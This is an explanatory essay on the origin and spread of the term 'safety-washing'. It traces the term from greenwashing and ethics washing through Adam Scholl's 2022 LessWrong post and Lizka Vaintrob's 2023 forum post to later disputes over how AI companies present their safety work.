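# Safety-washing: the origin and spread of the term in debates about AI

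## What does "safety-washing" accuse someone of, and where does "-washing" come from?

Safety-washing is presenting an AI product, project or company as safer, or as more useful to safety, than it is. For example, a company might announce a new safety team and promote it in interviews, but give it no power to delay a release. The team may employ good researchers, and some of their work may help. Critics would object to the company giving the false impression that the team has a say in which products it releases.

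"Safety-washing" is modeled on "greenwashing," the older charge that a company misleadingly presents itself or its products as better for the environment than they are. Writers on AI forums took up "safety-washing" in 2022, when critics of the industry were already using "ethics washing" for a related charge about ethics boards and principles. Alignment researchers, AI ethics critics, journalists and people at AI companies have since made the accusation, in that word or in others. These groups disagree about what "AI safety" covers, so a charge that looks obvious to one can look baseless to another.

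### From whitewash to greenwash

Whitewash is a cheap paint made of lime or chalk and water. The Christian Science Monitor's *No more glossing over ‘greenwashing’* dates the word to the 16th century and explains that the coating wore so badly that people had to redo their walls every two or three years. The layers could grow thick enough to hide the surface underneath. This led to the figurative sense, in which whitewashing a scandal means making it look clean.

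Most accounts credit "greenwashing" to a 1986 essay by Jay Westerveld, an American environmentalist and field biologist. According to Gatti, Conti and Seele (2025), in *A comprehensive guide to greenwashing phenomena, contexts, and trends*, Westerveld had been studying tooth-billed pigeons in Samoa and stopped at a resort in Fiji to surf. In his room he found a card headed "Save Our Planet" with the three green arrows of the recycling symbol. Guests who would reuse a towel were to leave it on the rack, and those who wanted a fresh one were to leave it on the floor. The hotel was expanding at the time and showed little regard for the nature around it. *What Is Greenwashing?*, a guide from the American environmental group NRDC, adds that reusing towels also saved the hotel money. Westerveld's essay, "It all comes out in the greenwash," summed up the hotel's message as "We'll destroy the environment,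 but make sure you reuse your towel." He told an interviewer in 2011 that the word had just come to him and seemed "kind of like whitewashing."

The evidence that Westerveld coined the term is weaker than the story suggests. Grammarphobia's *Greenwashing and pinkwashing* (2022) reports that a search of book, newspaper and scholarly databases did not find the 1986 essay. The search did find an earlier "greenwash," in an editorial of August 10, 1983 in *The Louisville Times*, which attacked a plan for open space between two Colorado cities as an "open space whitewash" that deserved the name "political greenwash." The first citation in the *Oxford English Dictionary* is from 1987, and Merriam-Webster's *Greenwashing* entry gives 1990 for the "-ing" form. Westerveld may still have come up with the word independently, since the pun on "whitewash" is easy enough for two people to make separately.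 But the evidence supports little more than saying that Westerveld is "credited with coining" it. Reicin's *Washing Away Deceptive Business Practices* (2024) likewise reports only that Westerveld is said to have "first popularized" the term.

Nothing in these records supports the claim, repeated in some writing about AI, that the term "greenwashing" dates from the 1960s. The still earlier examples that the Grammarphobia bloggers found had other meanings, such as money laundering or a thin wash of color. The mistake probably comes from confusing the practice with its name. The reference publisher EBSCO, for instance, describes greenwashing as spreading with the environmental movement and green consumer spending since the 1960s, but dates the word to 1986.

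Once "greenwashing" caught on, people attached "-washing" to other causes. "Sportswashing" means using sport to improve a reputation, and "humanewashing" refers to claims of humane treatment on meat and dairy labels. "Pinkwashing" acquired two unrelated meanings in two communities within a decade. Grammarphobia traces the word to a 2002 report on a California legislative hearing, where the head of a breast cancer charity used it for companies that had co-opted breast cancer awareness. In 2011 the writer Sarah Schulman used it in *The New York Times* for an Israeli campaign that contrasted the country's treatment of gays and lesbians with their treatment in the Arab world.

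### What the charge needs

Each of these accusations involves an audience that values something, a claim to provide it, a gap between the claim and the practice, and a benefit to whoever makes the claim. The table compares the towel card with the imaginary safety team.

| Part of the charge | Towel card | AI safety team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audience that values something | Guests who care about the environment | Customers, job applicants and officials who worry about AI |
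| Claim | Reusing towels helps save the planet | The team keeps the company's models safe |
| Gap | The hotel is expanding with little regard for nearby nature | The team cannot delay a release |
| Benefit | Smaller laundry bills and a greener image | Trust, easier hiring, perhaps less pressure for regulation |

An organization can greenwash without lying. Koch and Denner (2025), two communication researchers, define greenwashing as a discrepancy between environmental communication and environmental practice that makes an organization look greener than it is. False information can produce that discrepancy, but so can vague, irrelevant or selective information. The towel card was selective. Washing fewer towels does save water, but the card left out the building work. Gatti and colleagues describe a vague claim from 2021, when Adidas advertised its Stan Smith sneaker as "50% recycled." The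 French advertising regulator objected that the company had not backed up the figure and that readers could not tell what it referred to. It could have meant the materials in the shoe or what happened to the shoe at the end of its life.

The table omits intent because scholars of greenwashing disagree about it. Koch and Denner found that some treat greenwashing as a deliberate strategy, while others allow for honest mistakes or incomplete information. A case described by Gatti and colleagues shows why intent is hard to establish. In June 2018 McDonald's announced a switch to paper straws as part of its commitment to the environment. Months later *The Sun* published an internal memo in which McDonald's told staff to throw the straws out as general waste because, unlike the old plastic ones, they were not recyclable. McDonald's explained that the thickness of the paper caused trouble for recyclers.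 An outsider can see the gap between the commitment and the result, but usually can't tell whether the company meant to mislead its customers or just failed to check.

The same difficulty arises with AI. If safety-washing requires intent, a critic has to know what a company's executives believed about their own safety work. If it doesn't, a company that sincerely overrates its safety work is also guilty, but the accusation is much milder. People who use the word often don't say which they mean.

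In *Greenwashing Revisited* (2017), Seele and Gatti argued that existing definitions of greenwashing put too much weight on the intention to mislead and leave no room for unjust allegations. On their account, greenwashing requires both a misleading message and someone who accuses the sender of misleading. Taken literally, this means that a deception nobody notices isn't greenwashing, which is odd. But their account is a useful warning that the record of any "-washing" word is mostly a record of accusations, some of them unfair.

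A practice that is used to greenwash can also do some good. Guests in Fiji who hung up their towels did save water. In the *Oxford English Dictionary*'s 1987 citation, from the magazine of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, a speaker says that some unnamed builders of nuclear power stations create a lot of greenwash, "and thank god for it," because they also create very good nature reserves. So evidence that a company's safety team has done something useful does not by itself refute the charge of safety-washing. One also has to compare the team's work with what the company said about it.

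Size matters in that comparison. *How to spot and avoid greenwashing* (University of Technology Sydney, 2025) reports on focus groups with Australian travelers about hotels' sustainability messages. The travelers did not always believe the claims, and they thought steps such as skipping daily room cleaning were too small to count for much. They were complaining about proportion, not accusing the hotels of inventing these steps, and many complaints about AI safety work are of the same kind.

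The benefit is easiest to see when customers pay more because of the claim. In December 2023 the Italian antitrust authority announced fines over a Christmas cake that the influencer Chiara Ferragni had promoted with the bakery company Balocco. As Gatti and colleagues recount, the cake sold for over nine euros, against three for the unbranded version, on the promise that the difference would fund a children's cancer ward. The promise was misleading even though Balocco had donated, because the donation was a single fixed sum unrelated to sales. Balocco had also paid Ferragni more than a million euros. Critics called it "charitywashing." AI companies rarely put a price on safety in this way, so the benefit from an inflated safety claim is usually harder to trace.

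Scholars may not all accept these four parts, since even "greenwashing" has no agreed definition after decades of research. Koch and Denner reviewed 332 articles from 174 journals and counted 646 definitions. About 55% of these identified who does the greenwashing, 71% identified what gets greenwashed, and only 34% mentioned whom the message is for. Their own definition, quoted above, includes neither an audience nor a benefit. They think a single definition may not be desirable, given how many disciplines study the subject. The four parts are best used as a checklist for reading an accusation. If one is missing, a reader can ask why the writer chose a "-washing" word instead of calling the claim false.

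Safety-washing differs from AI washing, which *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) defines as exaggerating or inventing the AI in a product, for example by relabeling a rules-based workflow as "AI-powered." Someone who alleges safety-washing doubts what a company says about the safety of its AI, rather than whether the AI exists or does much.

### What "AI safety" covers

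With the towel card, everyone roughly knew what "good for the environment" meant, but people disagree about what "AI safety" means. Three terms help to show where they disagree.

*Capabilities* are what an AI system can do in general, such as reasoning, recalling knowledge or writing code, whether or not it is safe. *Alignment* is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. A model can become more capable without becoming better aligned. For example, it might get much better at finding flaws in software but be no more likely to respect the limits its operators set. The two can also be hard to separate, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is both easier to control and a better product. A company can honestly describe the same work as safety research or as product development. A 2024 paper measured that overlap using safety benchmarks,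 which are standard tests whose scores are meant to show how safe a model is in some respect.

*Existential safety* is the part of AI safety that aims to prevent human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. For many alignment researchers, this is the main reason to work on safety. AI ethics critics tend to start from harms to people now, such as discrimination by automated systems, and some distrust talk of extinction as a distraction from those harms. Journalists more often compare a company's promises with its conduct, without adopting either camp's definition. AI companies have a commercial interest in how safety is defined, because they are the usual targets of safety-washing accusations and can also make them against competitors.

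Suppose a company makes its chatbot less likely to produce sexist answers and advertises this as AI safety work. Someone who uses "AI safety" to mean existential safety may call that safety-washing, because the work does nothing to prevent extinction but is given the same name as work that might. Someone who cares about harm from systems already in use will find the "AI safety" label accurate. That second person may instead accuse a lab of safety-washing when it publishes essays on extinction while its current products harm people. Both accusers see a gap between what a company claims and what it does, but they could agree on every fact about the company and still disagree about where that gap is.

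### Counting the word apart from the accusation

The term "greenwashing" has been mistakenly dated to the 1960s, and anyone tracing "safety-washing" could make a similar mistake by confusing the history of the complaint with the history of the word. Jerry Mander, a former advertising executive, criticized corporate environmental advertising before "greenwashing" was in use, but he called it "ecopornography," so he belongs only in the history of the complaint.

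The same distinction applies to AI. A *direct use* is a source that contains the word "safety-washing," with or without the hyphen. An *equivalent accusation* is a source that makes a similar charge in other words. For example, a critic who dismisses a company's safety policy as "safety theater," meaning visible measures that do little to reduce risk, has made an equivalent accusation. This is evidence that people held the complaint, but not of who used the word or when. Keeping only direct uses, however, would leave out critics who made the case at length without using the term.

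This is a practical problem because the labels overlap. Elsayed classes a company's AI ethics pledge as AI washing if there is no policy, board or audits behind it. Another writer could easily call the same pledge safety-washing. Elsayed's example is at most an equivalent accusation, even though it fits the definition of safety-washing well.

A direct use of "safety-washing" shows that someone made the accusation in that word, but not whether the company deserved it or what the writer meant by "safety." "Pinkwashing," for example, acquired two meanings in nine years, and a search for the word alone would have mixed them together.

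## Who first applied the word to AI?

The earliest dated text to apply "safety-washing" to AI appears to be a short post by Adam Scholl, published on July 1, 2022, on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write. A commenter under the post, however, remembered hearing the word often in 2018 among people who worked on AI ethics. The commenter gave no dated example, but the memory is plausible because critics of the AI industry were adopting the term "ethics washing" that year.

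### Ethics washing, 2018 to 2020

Ethics washing means using ethics principles, boards or language to look responsible or to avoid regulation, without changing practice. Ben Wagner's short book chapter *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018) has the term in its subtitle. His footnote to the term points to a talk that Chris Marsden gave at a Cambridge conference on May 29, 2018, so it was already in use.

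Wagner complained that companies and governments were treating ethics as an easy alternative to regulation. He described a conference panel where a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. The health data of 1.6 million people had been shared in a DeepMind project without a legal basis, and according to Wagner, she blamed the British government for that.

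Wagner also criticized the European Commission, which had announced that it would base ethics guidelines for AI on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He asked why it didn't just call for technology to respect those rights, since people can go to court over a fundamental right but not over a company's failure to follow an ethics guideline. The Commission had hinted at stricter regulation later, without saying what would trigger it. Wagner expected it to act only after frequent and well-publicized violations, which would give anyone who wanted binding rules a reason to keep breaking the voluntary ones.

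He did not think all ethics work was empty, and proposed six minimum criteria for taking a framework seriously. Its makers should involve outsiders early and regularly, accept independent oversight, explain their decisions openly, and keep to a stable list of standards they can justify. They should also not let ethics replace human rights, and should state what happens when their commitments conflict with the law. He thought DeepMind and the Commission had both fallen short on many of these criteria.

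Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, belonged to the 52-member expert group that wrote the Commission's guidelines, but he attacked them as soon as they came out in April 2019. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, an op-ed for the German newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, he called the result a compromise he was not proud of. In extracts on the website of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he describes the ethics debate as "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy." He used "ethics washing" to mean that companies take part in ethical debates to postpone or prevent laws, as Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines*.

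His main evidence was how the group had handled its "red lines." It had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to list things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens as China does, automatically identifying people by their faces, and AI systems that hide the fact that they are AI. Metzinger said industry members then pushed to remove the term "red lines" from the whole document, and it does not appear in the final version. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organization BEUC, another member of the group, gave a similar account. By Klöver and Fanta's count, 26 of the 52 members came from companies or their lobbying associations, and four were experts in ethics.

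The group also had to recommend how the EU should regulate AI, but it broke off that discussion in November 2018 for fear of finishing the guidelines late. The delay fits Metzinger's accusation that industry was buying time, although it doesn't show that anyone planned it.

Industry pressure explains only some of what was removed. Metzinger and others had drafted a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems becoming so intelligent that they act independently. He considered these scenarios very unlikely but thought it wrong to ignore them. According to Klöver and Fanta, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if those concerns stayed in, and only a footnote remained. So the dispute over whether advanced AI poses such risks was already connected to the complaint about ethics washing in 2019.

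Metzinger also called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject. A writer who had worked with him on some of the drafts endorsed both the praise and the accusation in a blog post of April 9, 2019, *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Later that month Metzinger extended the accusation to universities. Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019) reports his warning that technology firms were paying for academic research to create an illusion of action.

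In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Elettra Bietti (2020) argued that technology companies were using the language of ethics to support self-regulation and hands-off government. She also criticized scholars and policymakers for responding with "ethics bashing," which reduces ethics to the boards and schemes that companies set up in its name. Some of them saw moral philosophy as a cover for bad behavior, and others dismissed it as ivory-tower talk. Bietti thought they were discarding something useful, since moral philosophy can help people judge those same boards and schemes. Critics of safety-washing who have heard many inflated claims about AI safety may similarly decide that all safety research is marketing.

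The term "ethics washing" spread well beyond these writers. In his 2026 comment *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, Edward Harcourt, interim director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, says that most people are now familiar with it.

### Safety words in other industries

Writers on workplace safety used "safewash" before "safety-washing" appeared in debates about AI. In December 2015, SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Annual Reports can encourage SafeWash!* (2015) discussed a study of what companies tell investors about workplace injuries. The study, O’Neill, Flanagan and Clarke's *Safewash!* (2016), appeared in the March 2016 volume of *Safety Science*. SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Are wellbeing programs “safe washing” their OHS performance?* (2024) calls it the first use of "safewash" for workplace safety.

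O'Neill and colleagues found that companies in hazardous industries published more injury figures than companies in safer ones, but that the figures were of little use for judging whether the companies were preventing serious injuries. Most were frequency rates that combined minor and severe injuries, so a year with one death and nine sprained wrists can look the same as a year with ten sprained wrists. The researchers saw signs that companies reported injuries this way to make their worst failures less visible to investors.

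The closest parallel found in aviation is an equivalent accusation against Boeing. *The Safety Charade as Tokenism in Safety*, a commentary responding to news reports from May 2019, accused the company of promoting safety slogans while it knew of problems with the 737 Max.

Critics of the car industry came closer. Nelson Law's *Autono-Trust* credits Liza Dixon, a researcher on driver assistance, with coining "autonowashing" in 2020 for unverified or misleading claims about how much human supervision a partly automated product needs. The Next Web (2020) covered her work that June and noted that Tesla, with its Autopilot and Full Self-Driving systems, was the obvious target but far from the only offender. Autonowashing resembles both AI washing and safety-washing because it exaggerates what the car can do by itself, and a driver who believes the exaggeration may stop watching the road.

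These examples show how readily people made the same pun in fields where safety is a selling point, but none of them directly applies "safety-washing" to AI.

### Scholl's post of July 1, 2022

Adam Scholl's *Safetywashing* (2022) begins with the example of a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron owns in southern California. Scholl wrote that Chevron spends little on maintaining the preserve but many millions on television advertisements that present it as evidence of the company's care for the environment.

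In a footnote, Scholl said he had traced this story to a book called *The Corporate Planet*, which he found unsympathetic to Chevron, as its title suggests. He had confirmed that the preserve and the advertisements existed, and the numbers had passed a rough check, but he would not have been "stunned" to learn that the claim was misleading.

Scholl next discussed the signs that ask hotel guests to reuse their towels, the kind that had annoyed Westerveld. He guessed that the signs were mildly good for the environment overall, and he was sure that some of the people who put them up cared. But the incentive behind such gestures made him suspicious. He thought that hotels would probably worry less about wasted water if utilities cost less, and that Chevron might take less interest in the El Segundo Blue butterfly if environmental regulations were cheaper to comply with.

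He then applied the same reasoning to alignment, a field that was rapidly attracting more money, attention and people each year. He predicted that this growth would give more people a reason to "misleadingly portray themselves or their projects as more alignment-friendly than they are." Claiming to work on alignment brings little reward when hardly anyone cares about it, but the label becomes useful once funders and talented recruits are looking for alignment projects, even to people whose work does little to justify it.

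Scholl's use of the word differs from ethics washing in what the accused stands to gain. Wagner and Metzinger thought companies wanted to put off laws, while Scholl worried about a research field's own money and people going to the wrong projects. His sense is also narrower than the general definition of safety-washing, because he was concerned with alignment and did not address issues such as discrimination by automated systems.

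Scholl thought some of this was already happening and gave one example, a recently launched company he did not name. It planned to train transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to use every API in the world. An API (application programming interface) lets one program operate another, so a model that could use all of them might book flights, send payments or run machinery. The company called this the "safest path to general intelligence."

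As Scholl understood it, the company had two reasons for saying that its work helped with alignment. The first was that it would collect feedback about what people prefer. The second was that people often wish AI systems could act more easily in the physical world, which a model can do once it knows how to use the APIs. Scholl didn't argue against these reasons in any detail. In a second footnote, he admitted that he had not spoken to anyone at the company and knew its plans only from its website. He guessed that the project would make it harder to keep artificial general intelligence safe, but acknowledged that he might be missing something.

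This is weak evidence that safety-washing was widespread in 2022, because it consists of one slogan from one company, read by someone who had not heard the company's side. The company's first reason is not absurd, since alignment researchers do use feedback about people's preferences to train models, and the founders may have believed what they wrote. The second reason is much weaker, because it shows that the product would be useful, not that it would be safe. Even if both reasons were good, they would not show that this was the *safest* path, because that depends on how it compares with all the others.

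Scholl was mainly proposing a name. He wrote that people find it easier to avoid something when they can notice it, and easier to notice it when it has a good "handle," or short label, so he suggested adopting "safetywashing." He did not say in the post whether he thought he had invented the word.

### The 2018 recollection

Some time in 2023 or early 2024, a LessWrong user called jacquesthibs commented that he had heard the term "safety-washing" a lot while working on AI ethics in 2018. It had seemed pretty well known among the people he talked to in that community, though he wasn't sure how widespread it was elsewhere. Scholl replied that he had searched LessWrong and Google for the word before writing and hadn't seen much, but that he might have missed it. jacquesthibs suggested that Scholl had found little because most of those conversations had taken place on Twitter and maybe on Slack.

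That explanation is reasonable, since Slack conversations are normally private and a Google search is a poor way to find old tweets. The pun was also easy to make in 2018, when people working on AI ethics had "ethics washing" as a model.

But jacquesthibs may have misremembered. Someone who worked on AI ethics in 2018 would very likely have heard "ethics washing," and five years later could easily have remembered it as "safety-washing," particularly under a post about safety-washing. He linked to no example. He also didn't say what people had meant by the word, so even if he remembered it correctly, they may have been complaining about something other than what Scholl had in mind.

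A dated tweet from 2018 would settle the matter. It would show that the word began among AI ethics critics and that alignment researchers either borrowed it or reinvented it several years later. Until someone finds one, the recollection is a good reason not to call Scholl the inventor, but it is too weak to justify crediting anyone else.

### Coining, reinventing and popularizing

Much like Westerveld with "greenwashing," Scholl made a memorable case for a word that someone else may have used earlier. Unlike Westerveld, he left a dated text that survives, and he looked for earlier uses and reported what he found.

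He also thought that other people could easily arrive at the word independently. He told jacquesthibs it was "a fairly natural riff" and mentioned a similar post that had appeared a few months after his on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site with many of the same readers. The later post links to Scholl's, which weakens the example, because its author may have taken the word from him. The author could also have thought of the word first and found Scholl's post afterward.

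*Safetywashing*, a paper on the construction industry by Ninan and Clegg (2024), is a better candidate for independent reinvention. Ninan and Clegg studied 106 news articles from 2018 about construction safety in India, along with 439 reader comments. They defined safetywashing as the strategic promotion of safety practices "without full disclosure of negative information" to improve an organization's image. Companies did this by, for example, explaining their safety initiatives to the press or associating themselves with pioneers in the field. Ninan and Clegg related the word to greenwashing, ethicswashing and "healthwashing," which concerns claims about nutrition. They submitted the paper on August 5, 2023, thirteen months after Scholl's post, so they could have seen it. But they were writing for engineers about building sites, and they could have modeled the word on greenwashing independently,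 as Scholl had.

Scholl has a much stronger claim to having popularized the word among people who worry about AI than to having coined it. GreaterWrong, an alternative website for reading LessWrong, lists 14 later posts and comments, dated from January 2023 to March 2026, that link to *Safetywashing*. They include a comment on Elon Musk's announcement of his company xAI and a 2026 post against AI evaluation regimes. The list probably understates how widely the word was used, because people can use a word without linking to its source. One LessWrong user, habryka, had been using it every week or two for a year and didn't know whether he had picked it up from Scholl. But nearly all of this happened on two closely connected forums, so the links can't show where journalists or AI ethics critics got the word.

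The term predates the 2024 paper on AI safety benchmarks whose title begins with "Safetywashing", though readers who start from the academic literature may credit that paper with it. Scholl's post appeared two years earlier, and Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of the paper, commented on the post in 2022. Ninan and Clegg's academic article, which also has "Safetywashing" in its title, went online on April 12, 2024, some months before the benchmark paper. The benchmark paper added a way to measure one kind of safety-washing.

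## How did alignment forums use and dispute the word?

Most commenters on Scholl's post agreed that alignment had a safety-washing problem or soon would, but they disagreed about the remedy and about whom the practice deceives. Scholl had accused one small company of mislabeling its project. Over the next four years, forum users accused the largest AI companies of safety-washing, and then the organizations that test those companies' models.

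### The 2022 comment thread

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who later co-wrote the 2024 benchmark paper, had already introduced a remedy with his colleagues, called X-Risk Sheets. These are questionnaires for researchers to include in any paper that they claim reduces existential risk from AI. The researchers have to explain how the work helps and give evidence that it does more than advance capabilities. As an example, Hendrycks linked to a sheet in a forecasting paper that he and his colleagues had put online the day before.

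The sheets reminded a commenter, Bird Concept, of the safety questionnaires in undergraduate psychology classes. Most students had run whatever study they wanted and bent their answers to fit just before the deadline, so that the faculty would let them proceed. Only the most conscientious had taken the form seriously, as a chance to show how diligently they could tick boxes. Bird Concept thought Hendrycks's example sheet had the same weakness. Its case was that better forecasts could inform political leaders and so help humanity cope with the upheaval AI might cause. Bird Concept replied that most AI papers can be made to look helpful at that level of abstraction. Bird Concept had spent about two years building a platform where top forecasters worked on questions about AI, and had stopped because the work didn't seem to matter for alignment. Bird Concept argued that if the sheets became common,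 researchers with nothing to say about safety would feel pressure to claim that their work helped, and safety-washing would increase.

TW123, who worked for Hendrycks, agreed that people would exploit the questionnaires but thought they could exploit blog posts, social influence and vagueness far more easily. In conversation, a researcher can give each listener a different reason why a paper matters for safety, but everyone who reads the sheet sees the same answer. Without the sheet, the forecasting paper would still have come out, and its authors could still have told funders it was relevant to safety, but Bird Concept would have had nothing in writing to criticize. TW123 also saw a trend of passing off capabilities papers as safety papers. Authors who filled in the sheet would have to admit that they were working on capabilities or put a contorted argument in writing, where others could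 refute it. TW123 would have worried about a sheet in every conference paper, but not about asking for one from people who wanted AI safety money or claimed to do safety research.

Who was right depends mostly on the readers, because a written claim helps only if somebody checks it. TW123 could say only that reviewers and funders should check, and in Bird Concept's story the faculty let the studies go ahead.

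MathiasKB accused himself of safety-washing, which in his account also deceives people doing the work. He had quit a well-paid job to become a policy trainee working on AI in the European Parliament, and he now thought he had been trying to "do something which looks like contributing to AI safety." He'd had only a strained idea of how his work would lead to safe AI. He was horrified that most of the people he talked to in AI policy seemed to be making similar mistakes. Many justified their work by its indirect benefits, such as building up the field, improving norms or gaining positions of influence. He compared this to banning plastic straws, which lets people who care about the climate feel useful while the main causes of warming continue.

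TW123 thought this suspicion of indirect benefits went too far, and gave the example of a billionaire who was funding AI safety research after starting a cryptocurrency exchange. The example is weaker now, because it presumably referred to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange, FTX, went bankrupt that November. TW123 argued more convincingly that nobody can calculate the importance of an AI policy in the way anyone can calculate that plastic straws are a small part of the climate problem.

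Scholl shared MathiasKB's worry and extended it to employers. He thought people often persuade themselves that working on capabilities will help with safety because a company's leaders give lip service to safety, even when the company devotes only a small fraction of its resources to it.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, wanted people to say "existential safety" or "x-safety" more often, because a company would struggle to advertise a less sexist chatbot as existential safety. In a comment in *All of Andrew Critch's Comments + Replies*, he says he had pushed for "AI x-safety" over "(long-term) AI safety" for about five years. TW123 also liked the term, and found "alignment" slippery because researchers can sometimes improve it without clearly reducing existential risk.

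Another commenter, Valentine, traced both greenwashing and safety-washing to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. By that reasoning, the label "alignment" becomes less informative to funders once it attracts money. Another comment made a similar point about the critics' own standards, arguing that both cynics and wishful thinkers adapt to what the people around them come to expect. X-Risk Sheets would have the same problem.

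The commenter jimrandomh found it hard to imagine that a smart person who looked at the API company's argument would fall for it. Safety-washing would work better on politicians and the public, and might help capabilities researchers feel at ease about their jobs. jimrandomh added that a bad argument can still be effective if people hear it mainly as a declaration of loyalty. A company that calls its product the "safest path" may only be signaling that it is on the side of AI safety. That does the company no harm unless there is a backlash, and few people have time to criticize the plans of minor AI companies.

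### Vaintrob's warning about companies

On January 13, 2023, Lizka Vaintrob published *Beware safety-washing* on the Effective Altruism Forum and cross-posted it to LessWrong the same day. In a footnote, she says she noticed Scholl's "very similar" post only after drafting hers. So she did not build her argument on his, though she could have picked up the word from someone who had read his post.

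People were still unsure what to call the practice. Vaintrob didn't know whether the word was more often spelled with or without a hyphen. In a comment on Scholl's post, steven0461 had pointed out that "safewashing" would be a closer parallel to "greenwashing." "Align-washing" would have fitted Scholl's narrower complaint best, but neither he nor Vaintrob used it in their posts.

Vaintrob's definition covers companies that wrongly persuade people that a product or practice is safe, or that safety is "a big priority" for them. Under the second half, a critic can accuse a company of safety-washing without finding a false statement about a product, as long as the company gives a false impression of how much it cares about safety.

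She listed four things such a company might do. It might concentrate on whichever approach to safety is most convenient. It might use "safety" to mean other things the public wants from AI, such as unbiased answers free of hate. It might start a safety team and feature it in the media without giving it much power. Or it might promote the idea that worries about AI safety are crazy. The last fits her definition poorly, because a company that calls safety concerns crazy is hardly pretending to prioritize them.

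She also named four harms, using examples from environmentalism for two of them:

- Confusion: people lose track of what matters. Someone who wants to help the climate may come to think that reusing towels is important.
- Accidental harm: people work for a harmful company or give it money because they don't know what it is doing.
- False security: people believe that things are improving and prepare less. A campaigner who persuades groups to "eat local" may think the tide is turning on the environmental impact of food, although other changes would do more.
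- Thwarted incentive: a company that can win customers' approval with a label has less reason to pay for the real thing.

MathiasKB's story has elements of the first and third, and the second resembles what Scholl had said about people who join capabilities companies. The fourth matters most for companies that take safety seriously, because they pay for precautions while their competitors get the same approval while spending less.

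To reduce the confusion, Vaintrob suggested using more specific terms, such as "existential safety," and having outsiders review more safety work. She asked people who work on AI safety to face the possibility that their own work is useless or harmful. She also proposed safety standards modeled on the Certified Humane label for animal products, but warned that companies might game them. She wanted people to call out safety-washing and explain why the work a company showcases does too little about the risks the company creates. She wasn't sure how much any of this mattered, and guessed that it wasn't the most valuable focus for most people.

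A commenter who had written a report on the Fair Trade movement used its history to explain her caution about standards. When major companies got involved in Fair Trade, existing standards seem to have weakened, and many weak certification schemes appeared. She called this weak evidence for limiting AI companies' say in safety decisions, but thought shutting them out completely would probably backfire.

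### A bludgeon against other approaches

Another commenter fully expected companies to safety-wash, because marketing yourself as good always costs less than being good. But the commenter thought the comparison with greenwashing was flawed in an important way, because outsiders can check a company's carbon emissions or how it treats animals, while nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. That makes it very hard to say objectively that a company is "doing it wrong."

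The commenter objected in particular to Vaintrob's example about unbiased and non-hateful AI, arguing that work on bias is relevant to safety because anyone who wants to make AI harmless in the future has good reason to make it harmless now. The commenter feared that people would use "safety-washing" as "a bludgeon against anyone who doesn't agree" with their favorite approach.

Vaintrob called this a good point and said she didn't want more bludgeons, but she questioned how well anyone knows the right approach to the climate or to humane food. She also wanted to separate people who do similar work for different reasons. One developer fears that AI will kill everyone and starts by learning how to stop a model from saying sexist things. Another thinks sexism is important in itself, which Vaintrob considered very good but a different goal from preventing extinction. A third finds AI safety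 too hard, knows what to do about sexism, and works on that under the name of "safety." Vaintrob expected the third to cause confusion and possibly harm.

The commenter replied by describing another kind of researcher, and identified as one. This researcher believes that misuse and misalignment could do serious damage, from increased sexism to deaths caused by misaligned weapons or medical systems, but finds the arguments about extinction flimsy. A team led by such a researcher would be making AI safer, but could be accused of safety-washing if it said so. Vaintrob's distinctions don't help much, because they depend on motives that outsiders rarely know. The commenter liked her suggestion of saying "existential safety," which lets both sides describe their work accurately.

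The objection is much stronger against some of Vaintrob's examples than others. A critic needs some idea of which approaches to safety work before accusing a company of choosing a convenient one, but only needs to know who can stop a release to accuse it of promoting a powerless safety team.

### The largest companies

Critch and Vaintrob had recommended the narrower term "existential safety" because it is harder to claim falsely. Another commenter under Vaintrob's post argued that using this term does not prevent safety-washing. The commenter accused Google, with its lab DeepMind, and OpenAI, with its partner Microsoft, of "existential safety washing," which the commenter considered "much worse than safety washing." The companies already claimed the term and had teams working on existential safety. The commenter thought the existence of these teams had placated the people most worried about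 extinction while the companies built the dangerous technology, and wanted those people to push for a moratorium on developing artificial general intelligence instead.

In another forum discussion, one participant doubted that companies would bother to fake work on existential risk. Most people find the topic weird, the participant argued, so a company that only wants goodwill can win it more easily with other kinds of safety work. Another participant replied that LessWrong readers have some influence and include good machine learning researchers whom companies want to hire, so Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI could all benefit from appearing to care about existential risk. This was close to Scholl's original worry about funders and recruits, but applied to three leading AI companies.

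GreaterWrong's lists of links show which news readers were discussing when they linked to the two posts. On July 11, 2023, a commenter linked to Vaintrob's post in a discussion of OpenAI's new Superalignment team, which was to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Three days later, Scholl's post came up in a discussion of Elon Musk's announcement of xAI. Commenters linked to Vaintrob's post again in May 2024, when Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team, resigned from OpenAI, and in June, when Sutskever started a company called Safe Superintelligence. The links are weak evidence of an accusation, since people also cite a post to say that it doesn't apply. But all of these discussions were about AI companies and their leaders, to whom Vaintrob had applied the word.

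Sometimes people used the word without accusing anyone. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024), Karnofsky announced that he was leaving Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, to write about AI risk at a think tank. He had promoted responsible scaling policies, in which companies commit to stronger protections, or to a pause, if their models become dangerous enough. One commenter asked him for other ideas that would appeal to a broad audience and actually reduce risk rather than "merely serve as applause lights or safety washing." Karnofsky suggested investigating worrying AI incidents and explaining them to the public. He also repeated his view that voluntary commitments were not enough and that regulation would be necessary.

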